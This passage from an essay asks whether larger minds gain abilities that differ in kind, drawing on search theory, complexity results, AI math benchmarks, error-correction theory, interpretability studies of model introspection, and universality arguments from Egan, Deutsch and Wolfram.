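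Experiments offer some support for part of this. Wolfram notes that something like concepts readily emerges when researchers train neural networks to pass data through a narrow channel, although it is not clear how grammar would. But a narrow channel cannot be enough by itself. Cats' brains do a lot of computing and cats communicate very little of the result, yet they have not developed abstract systems such as algebra. The bottleneck can also be within a single mind, since training already forces a network to compress what it learns from trillions of tokens into a limited number of parameters. If narrow communication turned out to be essential, engineers could build it into a large machine without shrinking its memory.

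### Where new concepts come from

A mind might be able to use very deep hierarchies of concepts but not add to them. Genewein and colleagues call this possible limit the "Abstraction Barrier" and credit the idea to their coauthor Alexander Lerchner. According to Lerchner, computation alone cannot discover basic new concepts, because only something that experiences the world can connect symbols to physical reality. Current models learned about force and causality from people who had already made that connection. If he is right, the models' advantage over people might consist only of speed and memory, and adding layers or loops would not change this.

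Genewein and colleagues illustrate the barrier with a model trained on as much text as today's models, but with only pre-Newtonian science. They think it very unlikely that such a model could reason its way to general relativity. They are probably right, but the example doesn't isolate the cause. People before Newton could not have done it either, and physicists needed more than two centuries of new mathematics and observations to develop the theory. A model without telescopes or experiments might fail because it lacks the evidence.

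In a more direct test described by Aenugu, GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, failed to come up with the concept of zero but learned it quickly from a few examples. Today's models are vastly larger, so this result is weak evidence about what they could do. Genewein and colleagues list impressive recent AI results, including hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in one batch, but a proof can be new without containing a new concept. Aenugu considers it an open question whether language models can do more than recombine existing abstractions.

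Even a machine that invented new concepts freely would have to find out which ones described the real world. Genewein and colleagues call this the "Embodied Bottleneck". Thinking faster does not speed up a chemical reaction, and nobody can simulate a new organism or the weather accurately for long enough to avoid observing it. Progress in abstraction in physics and biology might therefore be no faster than experiments allow. Mathematics largely avoids this delay because a computer can check a formal proof without an experiment, although it cannot check whether a new definition is worth having.

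## Searching under many constraints at once

A computer can check a formal proof, but someone has to find the proof first. Finding it means searching through possible arguments, much as planning a delivery round means searching through possible routes.

Searches become hard because choices multiply. If a problem takes d steps and offers b options at each step, it has b^d complete paths. With 10 options and 12 steps, that is 10^12, or a trillion.

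Because of this growth, extra computation deepens the search only slightly. When b is 10, a machine that can examine a trillion paths can search 12 steps ahead, and a machine a thousand times as powerful can search 15. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, this search gets one step deeper each year.

Learning to judge which options to pursue is a refinement, and here it helps much more than greater size. If a searcher can tell at a glance that seven of the ten options are not worth pursuing, b is in effect 3, and a trillion paths reach a depth of 12 ÷ log₁₀(3), or about 25 steps. A machine without that judgement would need to be ten trillion times as powerful to get as far.

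But judgement can also discard the right option. If it does so 1% of the time at each step, a correct path of 25 steps survives 78% of the time. At 5%, that falls to 28%. Mathematicians may have made this mistake with the unit distance conjecture, in which Paul Erdős proposed a limit on how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. An OpenAI model disproved it in May 2026 using tools mathematicians already had. In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, Melanie Matchett Wood of Harvard suggests that people's belief in the conjecture probably limited their progress. Andrew Sutherland of MIT adds, also in Scientific American, that experts may spend less time on a problem once it has a reputation for being hard.

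Some shortcuts carry no such risk. A chess player who finds one reply that refutes a move can ignore all the other replies to it. Alpha-beta pruning applies this rule in game-playing programs. It never changes the result, and at best it reduces b to its square root. In that best case, a b of 10 falls to about 3.2, so a search of a trillion positions can reach a depth of 24.

### When constraints make a search harder

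A constraint rules out possibilities, which can make a search easier or harder. Computer scientists often study this with a problem called satisfiability. In *OpenAI tehisaru kummutas eksponentsiaalse aja hüpoteesi*, Port compares it to drawing up a guest list for people who get on badly. Each person is either invited or not, so 10 people allow 1,024 possible lists, and 266 people allow more lists than there are atoms in the known universe.

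In the version called 3-SAT, every rule has three parts, such as "invite Ana, or invite Ben, or leave out Carl", and a guest list must satisfy at least one of them. A list breaks this rule only if it leaves out Ana and Ben and includes Carl, so each rule of this kind excludes one-eighth of all possible lists. In random 3-SAT, a computer randomly picks the three people in each rule and whether to invite or leave out each one.

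With two rules per person, so many lists work that a solver soon finds one. With ten, the rules contradict each other so quickly that a solver can soon prove that no list works. Standard solvers take longest near 4.27 rules per person, or 427 rules for 100 people, because a half-finished list can look promising for a long time before it fails. For large numbers of people, this is also about the ratio at which random problems switch from almost always having a solution to almost never having one.

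Simple counting places the switch at too many rules per person. The average number of working lists for n people and m rules is 2^n × (7/8)^m, which falls to one at about 5.19 rules per person. At 4.27 rules per person, where the switch actually occurs, 100 people would still have about 200,000 working lists on average. But a minority of problems with enormous numbers of working lists raise this average, while many others have none.

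The threshold is a property of the problem, so it is the same for every mind. A mind ten times larger could handle more people before the hardest cases became too hard for it, but those cases would still be near 4.27.

The difficulty of problems at a threshold does depend on the method. Suppose each rule instead named three people and required either an odd or an even number of them to come. Random problems of this kind switch from solvable to unsolvable at about 0.92 rules per person, and solvers that work by trial and error struggle there too. But these are parity rules, so ordinary algebra solves the problems quickly even at the threshold.

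### Keeping every constraint in view

A larger mind might avoid a common problem in planning, where fixing one violation causes another. For example, a host choosing guests under 427 rules might invite Ana to satisfy rule 12 but break rule 80, then drop Dev to fix rule 80 but break rule 301. If she could consider all the rules at once, she would see which ones each choice would break before making it.

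For guest lists, an index of the rules by person gives the host most of this benefit. Each rule names three people, so at 4.27 rules per person, each person appears in about 13 rules on average. To find out which rules inviting Ana would break, the host has to check only the 13 or so that name Ana. The program WalkSAT works in much this way. It picks a broken rule, counts how many other rules each possible repair would break, and usually makes the repair that breaks the fewest, with an occasional random change so that it doesn't get stuck. Even if the host could see all the rules at once, she would still have to search for a list that satisfies them.

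Wider attention could matter more in design, where one change may affect almost everything. A heavier bridge deck, for instance, changes the load on every cable, tower and foundation. Suppose a bridge must meet 30 requirements, and a random sketch has an independent 50% chance of meeting each one. A designer who can build 4 requirements into every sketch leaves the other 26 to chance, so she needs about 67 million sketches on average to find one that works. If she can build in 10 requirements, she needs about a million.

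That 64-fold saving could amount to a difference in kind in the practical sense. But the calculation counts sketches and leaves out the work of making each one. If the requirements interact, finding a sketch that meets ten of them may take a long search, which could use up the whole saving. Enlarging the designer's mind therefore helps only if she can produce such sketches quickly, for example because long practice has taught her what they look like. Most experiments on search vary the total amount of computation rather than the number of requirements a system considers together, so they test this idea only indirectly.

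### What more computation buys

Andy Jones's *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) measured how computation affects skill at Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing stones and try to connect opposite sides of a board. In each program Jones trained, a neural network suggested promising moves and estimated who was winning, while a tree search explored what might follow. Until play became perfect, a program with twice its opponent's computation won about two-thirds of their games. Jones noted that a player who draws twice as many random numbers as her opponent has the same two-thirds chance of drawing the highest.

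Each extra row and column on the board multiplied the computation needed for perfect play by about seven. Jones also found that training and search could partly replace each other, with ten times more computation in training making up for about 15 times less during play. Some of that extra training went into larger networks, so enlarging a system can also improve the judgement that narrows its search. The earlier comparison, in which better judgement beat raw size, left out the computation needed to produce that judgement.

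Reasoning models show a similar mix of gains and limits. *s1* (Muennighoff et al., 2025) made a language model think longer by adding "Wait" whenever it was about to stop. Its score on 30 competition problems rose from 50% to 57%, a gain of two problems, and further repetition stopped helping. More thinking also helps little when a system already gets nearly everything right, as GPT-6 Astra does on ARC-AGI-3 under the Provider Adapter harness.

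Results on unsolved problems are harder to interpret, because companies seldom publish their failures. In August 2026 OpenAI released solutions to ten old problems and said it had spent less than $2,000 on each. Willison (2026) pointed out in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that OpenAI had not revealed how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success.

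Epoch AI, a research institute that measures AI progress, tested five models on a fixed list of 68 of Erdős's open conjectures. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, describes how Bloom chose conjectures that he judged both difficult and interesting. Each model got one attempt at each conjecture, with up to $300 and 72 hours of working time. It had to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

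A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68, at costs of $218 and $247. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Epoch did not yet know Astra's prices, so Astra's failed attempts cost about $550 each, nearly double the intended budget. With the extra spending, Astra found a third solution, at $405, which Epoch did not count.

Epoch then gave Astra further attempts with larger budgets and different software. Across all the attempts, including the first run, it solved five conjectures:

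| Conjecture | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Conjecture 1 dates from 1931 and concerns sets of numbers in which every subset has a different sum, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. Erdős thought the largest of n such numbers must be at least some fixed fraction of 2^n, but Astra disproved this.

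All these attempts cost over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the first run, so roughly 11 times the spending produced two and a half times as many solutions. The comparison is loose, since the setups varied and some of the money went on solving the same conjectures again. Ten of the 14 successes came from two conjectures that Astra solved every time, while 172 attempts at 56 others all failed. Repeated attempts mainly help with the few problems at the edge of what a model can do.

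The trial probably understates the models' mathematical ability, because a correct argument can be very laborious to write in Lean. The disproof of the unit distance conjecture took 18 pages in ordinary language and 1.2 million lines in Lean, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026).

The results were also soon out of date. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 of the 68 conjectures as solved by 29 October, many of them in a release of over 700 proofs by OpenAI. At least 12 conjectures that Astra failed to solve in the trial had therefore been solved two months later. Epoch gives no budgets for these outside solutions, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from a better model rather than more computation.

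### What complexity theory rules out

Complexity theorists study how the time needed to solve the hardest cases of a problem grows with their size. The class P contains yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, which grows no faster than some fixed power of the size, such as its cube. The class NP contains yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. 3-SAT is NP-complete, so a polynomial-time method for solving it would make every problem in NP solvable in polynomial time.

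Most theorists believe that no such method exists. If they are right, enlarging a mind can't overcome the worst cases. For example, if a method takes 2^n steps, a machine a billion times as powerful can handle only 30 more variables. But the belief rests partly on decades of failed attempts, and Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) points out that these are not mathematical evidence.

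The exponential time hypothesis, which holds that every method for solving 3-SAT with n variables needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case for some fixed c above zero, now appears to be false. In October 2026 OpenAI announced a disproof with a version in Lean, and Anthropic released its own soon afterwards. Lance Fortnow writes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that it is safe to assume the hypothesis is false, although he had not verified the proof himself. Two researchers who proposed the hypothesis are helping to organise an independent review, but the reviewers do not want their involvement treated as certification, according to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*.

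The new method's running time is far from polynomial. Its exponent grows in proportion to n × log log n ÷ √(log n), which is much smaller than n only when n is extremely large. If the constant of proportionality were 1 and the logarithms were in base 2, the exponent would not drop to half of n until there were about 10^77 variables. Russell Impagliazzo, who helped propose the hypothesis, says in The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* that almost nobody will notice immediate consequences. His colleague Ryan Williams thinks the result could still lead to much more efficient computing.

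Proofs that a problem is hard can be just as uninformative about problems of ordinary size. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both released proofs of a 1970s conjecture about the permanent, a quantity calculated from a table with n rows and n columns. The conjecture is that no polynomial in n limits the number of additions and multiplications needed to calculate it. Anthropic's proof gives a minimum that grows like e^((log n)^(4/3)), up to a constant in the exponent. If that constant were 1, a table with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns would need at least about 500,000 operations, which is fewer than its million entries. The best known method takes around 2^1000 operations for a table of that size.

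A particular problem may also be easier than worst-case results suggest, because real problems often have structure that a solver can exploit. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* describes a search for the shortest round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden. The number of possible routes has about 99,000 digits. According to Fortnow, the best general method for this type of problem, the travelling salesman problem, takes roughly 2^n steps for n places, which here is a number with about 7,500 digits. Yet researchers found the shortest route and proved that it was the shortest, using the equivalent of about 85 years on one computer. They could eliminate whole groups of routes at once by showing that every route with some feature must be too long.

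Keld Helsgaun found the shortest route in March 2003, fourteen months before researchers finished proving that it was the shortest. By June 2003, they knew that no route could be more than 69 units shorter than his, which was 855,597 units long. A much larger mind might have finished the proof in an afternoon, but even if a shorter route had existed, it would have saved a driver less than 0.01 percent of the distance.

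## Detecting and correcting one's own errors

Helsgaun found the shortest route through Sweden long before anyone could be sure it was the shortest. Finding a right answer is different from knowing that it is right, and a mind that can't tell its good answers from its bad ones will use both in its later reasoning.

### The steps of self-monitoring

A bookkeeper who adds up 200 invoices needs some idea of how likely her total is to be wrong, because she can't recheck everything. Her confidence is well calibrated if she is right about 80% of the time when she feels 80% sure. She will skip checks she needs if she is overconfident, and waste time rechecking correct work if she is underconfident.

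If she does check, she has to notice that something is wrong, for instance because the bank's figure is $90 higher than hers. Comparing the figures won't reveal the error if the bank's figure contains the same mistake. She then has to find the error. A difference divisible by nine often means that someone has swapped two digits, such as writing 340 for 430, but she could still blame the wrong invoice. Next she has to correct the error without introducing a new one.

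She also has to decide when to stop checking. If there is still a 1-in-1,000 chance of an error that would cost the firm $1,000, another ten-minute check that catches nine in ten such errors would save 90 cents on average, which is less than her time is worth.

### What checking adds to a long task

Suppose a worker gets 1% of steps wrong, but catches and repairs 90% of these errors before they do harm. Only 0.1% of her steps then stay wrong. By the formula for long tasks, the number of steps she can complete with a 50% chance of success grows from about 69 to about 693. Repairing a fraction c of her errors multiplies this number by about 1 ÷ (1 − c), so raising c from 90% to 99% multiplies it by ten again.

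Self-monitoring may stop improving once a mind catches all its mistakes, but as the mind approaches that point, the tasks it can do grow longer without limit.

A weakness at any step of error correction reduces the gain. A worker who is 90% reliable at each of detecting, locating and repairing an error fixes only 73% of her errors (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), so her run length grows 3.7-fold instead of the tenfold she would get from fixing 90%.

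Checking can make the work worse. Suppose the worker who repairs 90% of her errors also changes 1% of her right steps into wrong ones. Her final error rate is 0.1% + 0.99%, or 1.09%, slightly higher than the 1% she would have had without checking. Because most of her steps were right to begin with, even a low rate of mistaken corrections adds many errors.

### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

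In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, lectures given in 1952 and printed in 1956, the mathematician John von Neumann asked whether a machine could be more reliable than its parts. He assumed that every part has a fixed chance of failing each time it acts. Without correction, the errors accumulate until the output is no better than a coin toss.

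Von Neumann's basic remedy was voting. An engineer builds three copies of a machine, gives them the same data, and sends their results to a part that outputs whatever at least two of them agree on. The voting part is unreliable too, and fails with probability ε. If each copy is wrong with probability η, and their errors are independent, the error rate after the vote is:

ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³)

The last bracket is the chance that at least two of the three copies are wrong. If η is 5% and ε is 1%, one round of voting lowers the error rate to about 1.7%, and further rounds bring it close to 1.03%. If ε is 20%, one round raises the error rate from 5% to about 20%, and further rounds push it towards 50%, where the output carries no information. The threshold between these two outcomes is ε = 1/6.

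Voting alone is not enough, because a computer also has to combine different signals. Von Neumann's first complete design needed each part's error probability, ε, to be below 0.73%, and roughly tripled the number of parts for every extra step in the longest chain of operations. A chain of 160 steps would multiply the number of parts by about 2 × 10^76.

He therefore proposed replacing each wire with a large bundle of wires that carry the same signal. A bundle means "yes" if at least 93% of its wires are on and "no" if at most 7% are. After each operation, extra parts bring a nearly unanimous bundle closer to unanimity, which stops small errors from building up. This design works if ε is below about 1.07%. When ε is 0.5%, a bundle of 1,000 wires fails in about 3% of operations, while one of 10,000 fails about three times in ten billion.

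Below the threshold, a modest increase in redundancy allows a much longer computation. Von Neumann estimated that a machine with as many parts as the brain would need bundles of about 23,000 wires to run for six months between serious errors, and about 28,000 to run for 10,000 years. Above the threshold, the risk of failure cannot be reduced below a fixed minimum, however large the bundles are.

Of the five capacities, detecting and correcting one's own errors is the best candidate for a true threshold. Enlarging a machine allows computations of any length if its parts are reliable enough, but achieves almost nothing if they are slightly too unreliable. Refinement and expansion therefore depend on each other here, since someone has to improve the parts before adding more of them helps.

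It is doubtful that brains work this way. In *Reliable Systems Using Unreliable Units*, Warren McCulloch, a founder of neural network theory, recalls that von Neumann was unhappy with his result because it required better neurons than he could expect in real brains. The threshold also depends on everything in the system being unreliable. Gács (1986) points out that such a system must actively maintain even its stored information, because that information decays. A person with a notebook is better off, since written notes last without constant upkeep. The threshold would therefore produce a difference in kind in the strict sense only for a mind whose tools were as unreliable as its thinking.

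A true threshold also does not have to cause a sudden jump in ability. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes MAKER, a system that divides a task into single steps and asks a language model for several independent answers to each. It accepts an answer once it leads every other answer by k votes. MAKER completed a million steps without an error, and the k required grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

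The cost depends on how accurate the model is at a single step. Suppose each step has two possible answers and the aim is a 90% chance of getting a million steps right:

| Accuracy on one attempt | Lead needed | Average attempts per step |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 8 votes | about 10 |
| 60% | 40 votes | about 200 |
| 51% | 402 votes | about 20,000 |
| 50% | no lead is enough | – |

A model that improved steadily from 50% to 90% would cross a real threshold at the start, but the task would still take an enormous amount of computation at first, then gradually less.

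### When every copy makes the same mistake

These calculations all assume that errors are independent. Von Neumann's design shuffles the wires in each bundle to keep them independent, because otherwise a machine can keep repeating a mistake.

Suppose 1% of steps go wrong and a tenth of these errors come from a false belief that every copy shares. Voting among the copies can remove the other errors, but it can't reduce the error rate below 0.1%. Even a thousand copies would have no better than even odds of completing 693 steps without an error.

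Repeated attempts by one language model can repeat the same error, since they all use the same parameters. An author who proofreads her own book has a similar problem, because she tends to read what she meant to write. A debate between models may not help either. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) excludes general debate from its main theory because the messages can be persuasive and confidently wrong. Checking a proof with a program such as Lean is much safer, because the program applies fixed rules regardless of how plausible the theorem seems.

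### Self-correction in language models

In 2023, language models were poor judges of their own reasoning. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) found in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that models struggled to correct their answers without outside feedback and sometimes made them worse, possibly because they changed answers that were already right. Other researchers disputed the general conclusion in *Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024).

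Part of the trouble may have been locating errors. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) cites an earlier paper which found, according to its title, that models "cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them given the error location". If so, a model could have most of the skill it needs to repair errors and still gain little from a general instruction to check its work.

More recent models recover better from at least some mistakes. The reasoning models that Sinha and colleagues tested were no less accurate when the record contained earlier wrong answers. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) made Claude Sonnet 4.5 begin its replies with obvious errors, such as the wrong capital city. The model corrected itself or stopped in nearly every case, and argued for the error only 3% of the time. Because these errors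 were so obvious, the result is only weak evidence that the model would notice a subtle slip halfway through a long proof.

### Injected concepts

A model can write that it feels unsure without having examined its own state, because its training text is full of people describing their doubts. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a test designed to be hard to pass by imitation alone. The results first appeared in October 2025, along with a summary in Anthropic's *Signs of introspection in large language models* (2025).

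Lindsey recorded a Claude model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers, as it processed a request such as "Tell me about dust". He subtracted the average activations for other words, which left a pattern that roughly represents dust. Later he told the model he might inject a thought, added the pattern to its activations at one layer, and asked whether it detected anything.

The model succeeded only if it gave a coherent answer, said yes, named the concept, and reported the injection before mentioning the word. The last condition excluded cases where the model could have inferred the injection from its own output.

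Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best layer, about two-thirds of the way through the network. None of the released models claimed to detect an injection in 100 trials without one. The injected patterns also didn't make Opus 4.1 more likely to say yes to unrelated questions, so they were not simply making it more agreeable.

An error monitor with this record would give few false alarms but miss four out of five errors. Even if it caught and repaired a fifth of ordinary errors, which nobody has shown, the average stretch of work between uncorrected errors would grow by only a quarter. Opus 4.1 also did much worse without a hint. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, just 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had noticed the injected concept.

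In another experiment, closer to everyday error checking, Lindsey put an out-of-place word, "bread", into Opus 4.1's reply and then asked the model about it. The model normally called the word an accident. But when he also added the pattern for "bread" to the model's activations from before the reply, it accepted the word as intended. The model apparently compares its output with an internal record of what it was about to say. Such a check can catch an unintended word but not a mistaken belief, because output that reflects a mistaken belief still matches the intention.

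Lindsey accepts that the setting is unnatural and that the mechanism could be shallow. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the injection test on large open-source models and found that the models could detect an anomaly even when they couldn't reliably identify it.

It is also unclear how much the ability depends on size. Opus 4 and 4.1 were the most capable models Lindsey tested, but performance among the others did not follow capability closely. Uzay Macar and Li Yang (2026), whom Lindsey advised, found that the ability was absent in base models, which have learned only to predict text, and emerged during later training. That training doesn't change the network's size, so the improvement looks more like refinement than expansion.

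### The global workspace experiments

Gurnee and colleagues, also at Anthropic, looked for the part of a model's activity that the model can put into words. They took the idea from global workspace theory in neuroscience, according to which the brain runs many specialised processes in parallel and broadcasts only a small selection of their results to all of them.

The Jacobian lens converts the activations at any layer of a language model into a list of words the model is disposed to produce. To build it, researchers calculated how small changes in each layer's activations affect the model's chance of producing each word in its vocabulary, either immediately or later in the text. They averaged these effects over 1,000 texts to separate a general tendency to produce a word from the peculiarities of one context.

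For example, Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". The word "spider" appears in its middle layers, although it is in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed to "6". Across 50 similar questions, these swaps produced the intended answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

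These patterns account for less than a tenth of the variation in the activations, but some kinds of thinking depend heavily on them. When the researchers removed the ten strongest patterns at each point in the text across a wide band of layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, while scores on multiple-choice knowledge tests hardly changed.

Some of the words suggest self-monitoring. The researchers told Sonnet 4.5 not to think about the Golden Gate Bridge while it copied an unrelated sentence. It copied the sentence perfectly, but "bridge" and "damn" appeared in the lens. Across 40 topics, "damn" appeared in 82% of trials and words beginning with "fail" in 93%, compared with 30% and 17% in the base model. Neither appeared when the model was told to think about the topic.

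In another experiment, the researchers asked the model a question of values and started its reply with the option it had previously rejected. The word "BUT" became prominent in the lens, yet the model still argued for that option 88% of the time. A network can therefore contain a sign of conflict without correcting its answer.

Anthropic invited Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the workspace theory of the brain, to comment on the work. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) describes the findings as preliminary signs of self-monitoring. They are struck that the base model seems to have a workspace but no self-monitoring, which again suggests that self-monitoring comes from training. They also stress differences from the brain, including the model's lack of a lasting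 memory of events. The workspace contains about 25 active words at a time, but many overlap, and a later analysis found only around six distinct ideas, so the workspace may be only slightly larger than human working memory. In the same commentary, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind reports a partial replication on an open model.

The evidence of self-monitoring is weaker than the evidence for the workspace. Gurnee and colleagues concede that "damn" could be a response to the instruction itself rather than to the model's failure to follow it. The lens also misses some error detection. Sonnet 4.5 could still detect a French sentence in a Spanish passage after the researchers had replaced its pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French", so this check seems to happen outside the workspace. Nobody has yet shown that models with stronger signs of self-monitoring make fewer mistakes.

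### Limits on self-knowledge

No mind can hold a complete model of itself and still have memory left to consult it. A machine with n bits of memory has 2ⁿ possible states, so a model that can represent all of them needs all n bits. Compression can shorten the descriptions of some states, but no method can shorten them all.

A machine also cannot run a perfect simulation of itself at a higher speed. If the simulation ran twice as fast as the machine, it would have to contain another simulation running four times as fast, and so on forever. Perfect self-prediction fails too, because a machine could predict its next answer and then give the opposite one.

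Checking an answer rarely requires fully simulating the mind that produced it. Someone looking for two whole numbers above one that multiply to 8,633 may have to try many divisions, but she can check 89 × 97 with a single multiplication. Something like a business plan is much harder to check, because the only sure test may be to carry it out.

Each further check also uses time and computing power. Suppose each one takes as much of both as the original work and repairs 90% of the remaining errors. Two checks would then triple the total time and computing power and make the average error-free run about 100 times longer, while three would quadruple the total and make the run about 1,000 times longer. The extra work would be well worth doing if each check could find errors that the previous ones had missed. But if a tenth of the original errors come from a belief that all the checks share, the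 first check may find every error that the later ones could.

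## Universal computation and the physical limits on larger minds

Extra checks take time, as do almost all other ways of compensating for a small mind. The most general objection to enlargement is that a small mind lacks only time and storage, since anyone who can follow rules and has enough paper can already carry out any procedure that a larger mind could.

### Patience and a very large notebook

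The science fiction writer Greg Egan compares minds to computers in *Interview with Greg Egan* (2009). Once a computer can perform a small set of basic operations, a programmer can make it do any calculation that any other computer can do, a property called Turing completeness. Egan's 1988 Amiga could have done anything his 2008 iMac did if he had been willing to swap floppy disks all day. He suspects that minds are similar. If aliens with a billion-year head start told us what they knew, he believes we could understand it "given enough patience, and a very large notebook".

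The one exception he allows is that the old computer could not respond to outside events in real time. This matters a good deal for minds, since a driver, for example, may have only seconds to work out how to avoid a lorry.

David Deutsch, the physicist who founded the field of quantum computation, makes a stronger claim about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning machines that can think as generally as people. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, Deutsch (2019) writes, "Human brains can think anything that AGIs can." The only limits he allows are speed and memory, which he expects technology to equalise. In Patel's interview *David Deutsch*, he divides the argument into hardware and software.

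The hardware half of Deutsch's argument resembles Egan's. In Naval's *Deutsch Files II*, Deutsch says aliens could have computers that are "faster and have more memory, but that's it". He treats this as a fact about physics. In an article on the Oxford Martin School's website, he argues that a computer can in principle emulate the behavior of any physical object in as much detail as desired. If some brains had a special part for mathematical insight, an artificial device that sent the same signals to the rest of the brain could replace it.

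The software half concerns understanding. Deutsch, following the philosopher Karl Popper, holds that thinking means creating explanations by guessing and then criticising the guesses. He thinks every thinking being must do this in fundamentally the same way, so no explanation is permanently out of reach for people. The astronomer Martin Rees disagrees and suspects that some truths may be as far beyond us as quantum mechanics is beyond apes.

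Mathematicians have proved that one universal computer can imitate another. This claim about hardware is much better supported than the claim that every thinker can understand every explanation, which nobody has proved.

Stephen Wolfram extends the idea of universality to most of nature. In *A New Kind of Science*, he writes that almost all "processes that are not obviously simple can be viewed as computations of equivalent sophistication". He calls this the Principle of Computational Equivalence, and in the chapter of that name he presents it as "a bold hypothesis", not a theorem. Part of the evidence is that some extremely simple systems are universal. In rule 110, a row of black and white cells changes step by step, and each cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Eight cases define the rule, yet with the right starting pattern it can perform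 any computation.

The principle is too broad to settle what larger minds could do. Wolfram accepts that it makes people "no more sophisticated than all sorts of simple programs". By that standard, a physicist is no more sophisticated than a turbulent stream, although only the physicist can explain how the stream flows. In his essay on bigger brains, Wolfram says there would be little to discuss if the question were about computation in general. But brains have the narrower task of turning large amounts of sensory data into a few decisions. They have a fixed number of neurons and very little working memory, which is one reason people can't run computer code in their heads. He therefore treats the effects of brain size as an open question.

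One reader of Egan's interview objected that earthworms have neurons too, so by the same argument they should be able to understand people. But parts that could form a universal computer don't make one until they are suitably arranged, and nobody can teach a worm to follow written instructions. There is thus at least one difference in kind, in the strict sense, between minds that can follow arbitrary rules and minds that cannot, and Egan claims that people already can.

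### Simulating a larger mind by hand

Universality says nothing about cost. Wolfram gives rough figures for the human brain of 100 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections. Each neuron responds in a few milliseconds, and perhaps a billion of them, or 1%, are firing at any moment. Imagine a mind ten times larger, and a person who simulates it with pencil and paper under these assumptions:

- The larger mind has 10^15 connections, and 1% of them carry a signal at any moment.
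- The person updates the simulation 200 times for each second of the larger mind's thought.
- Each active connection takes one step of arithmetic per update.
- She completes one step a second and never sleeps.

Simulating one second of the larger mind's thought then takes 10^15 × 0.01 × 200, or 2 × 10^15, steps, which is about 63 million years of work. In 13.8 billion years, the age of the universe, she would simulate less than four minutes of thought, and an hour would take about 17 times as long. She would also have to record the strength of every connection in her notebook. With 1,000 numbers on each page, the notebook would be about 50,000 kilometres thick, roughly four times the diameter of the Earth.

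These assumptions could easily be wrong by a factor of 100. But even if the work were 100 times easier, the age of the universe would allow only about six hours of thought.

She might also understand nothing at the end, because she would have spent the whole time multiplying and adding. The notebook would contain the larger mind's answer, but it could be a proof she can't follow, and her own thinking would be no different.

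For a mind that can follow rules reliably, universality rules out a difference in kind in the strict sense, at least for problems without a deadline. It clearly doesn't rule out a difference in the practical sense, because a problem that takes the larger mind an hour could take the smaller one longer than the universe has existed. Some ideas may still be beyond human understanding altogether, but a simulation can't show whether any are.

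### Explaining instead of simulating

Egan could reply that nobody would need to simulate the aliens, because they could explain their conclusions. An explanation can be far shorter than the thinking behind it, and shorter than a complete record of the steps. The ordinary version of the unit distance disproof is 18 pages long, while reading the Lean version at ten seconds a line would take more than 400 eight-hour days.

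This is the best defence of universality, but it works only if a short explanation exists. A bridge design might work only because of 500 small compromises among its parts, with no explanation much shorter than the full list. A person could check each compromise and still not see why the whole design was better than its rivals. Even where a short explanation exists, a smaller mind might never have found it.

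Deutsch acknowledges to Patel that people could not solve many travelling salesman problems within the age of the universe. He attributes this to a shortage of speed and memory, which he thinks people can fix by adding more of both. But adding memory to a mind is expansion, so his remedy implies that a larger architecture can do things that the smaller one can't do in practice. His actual objection is to the idea that only machine minds would grow.

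Patel doubts that brains are so easy to expand. A person with a supercomputer can do a quintillion sums in a second, but she still has to read the results and can relate only about four chunks of information at a time. To equal a machine with a larger working memory, she would need a device that enlarged her own, and Deutsch does not describe how such a device would work.

He also guesses that surgeons could, in principle, give an ape a fully human intellect by making intricate changes to its neurons. Apes have much less memory than people, but people use only a little of theirs at any moment. If he were right, a brain's size would matter less than its programming. Nobody can test this yet, and such extensive rewiring might count as redesigning the brain.

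Deutsch has better evidence from prehistory. He argues that our ancestors' brains were adequate for thinking hundreds of thousands of years before there was much progress, and he blames the delay on cultures that suppressed new ideas. If so, the contents of a mind can make an enormous difference without changing its architecture. But this would show only that people used their brains badly for a long time, and it leaves open what larger brains could do.

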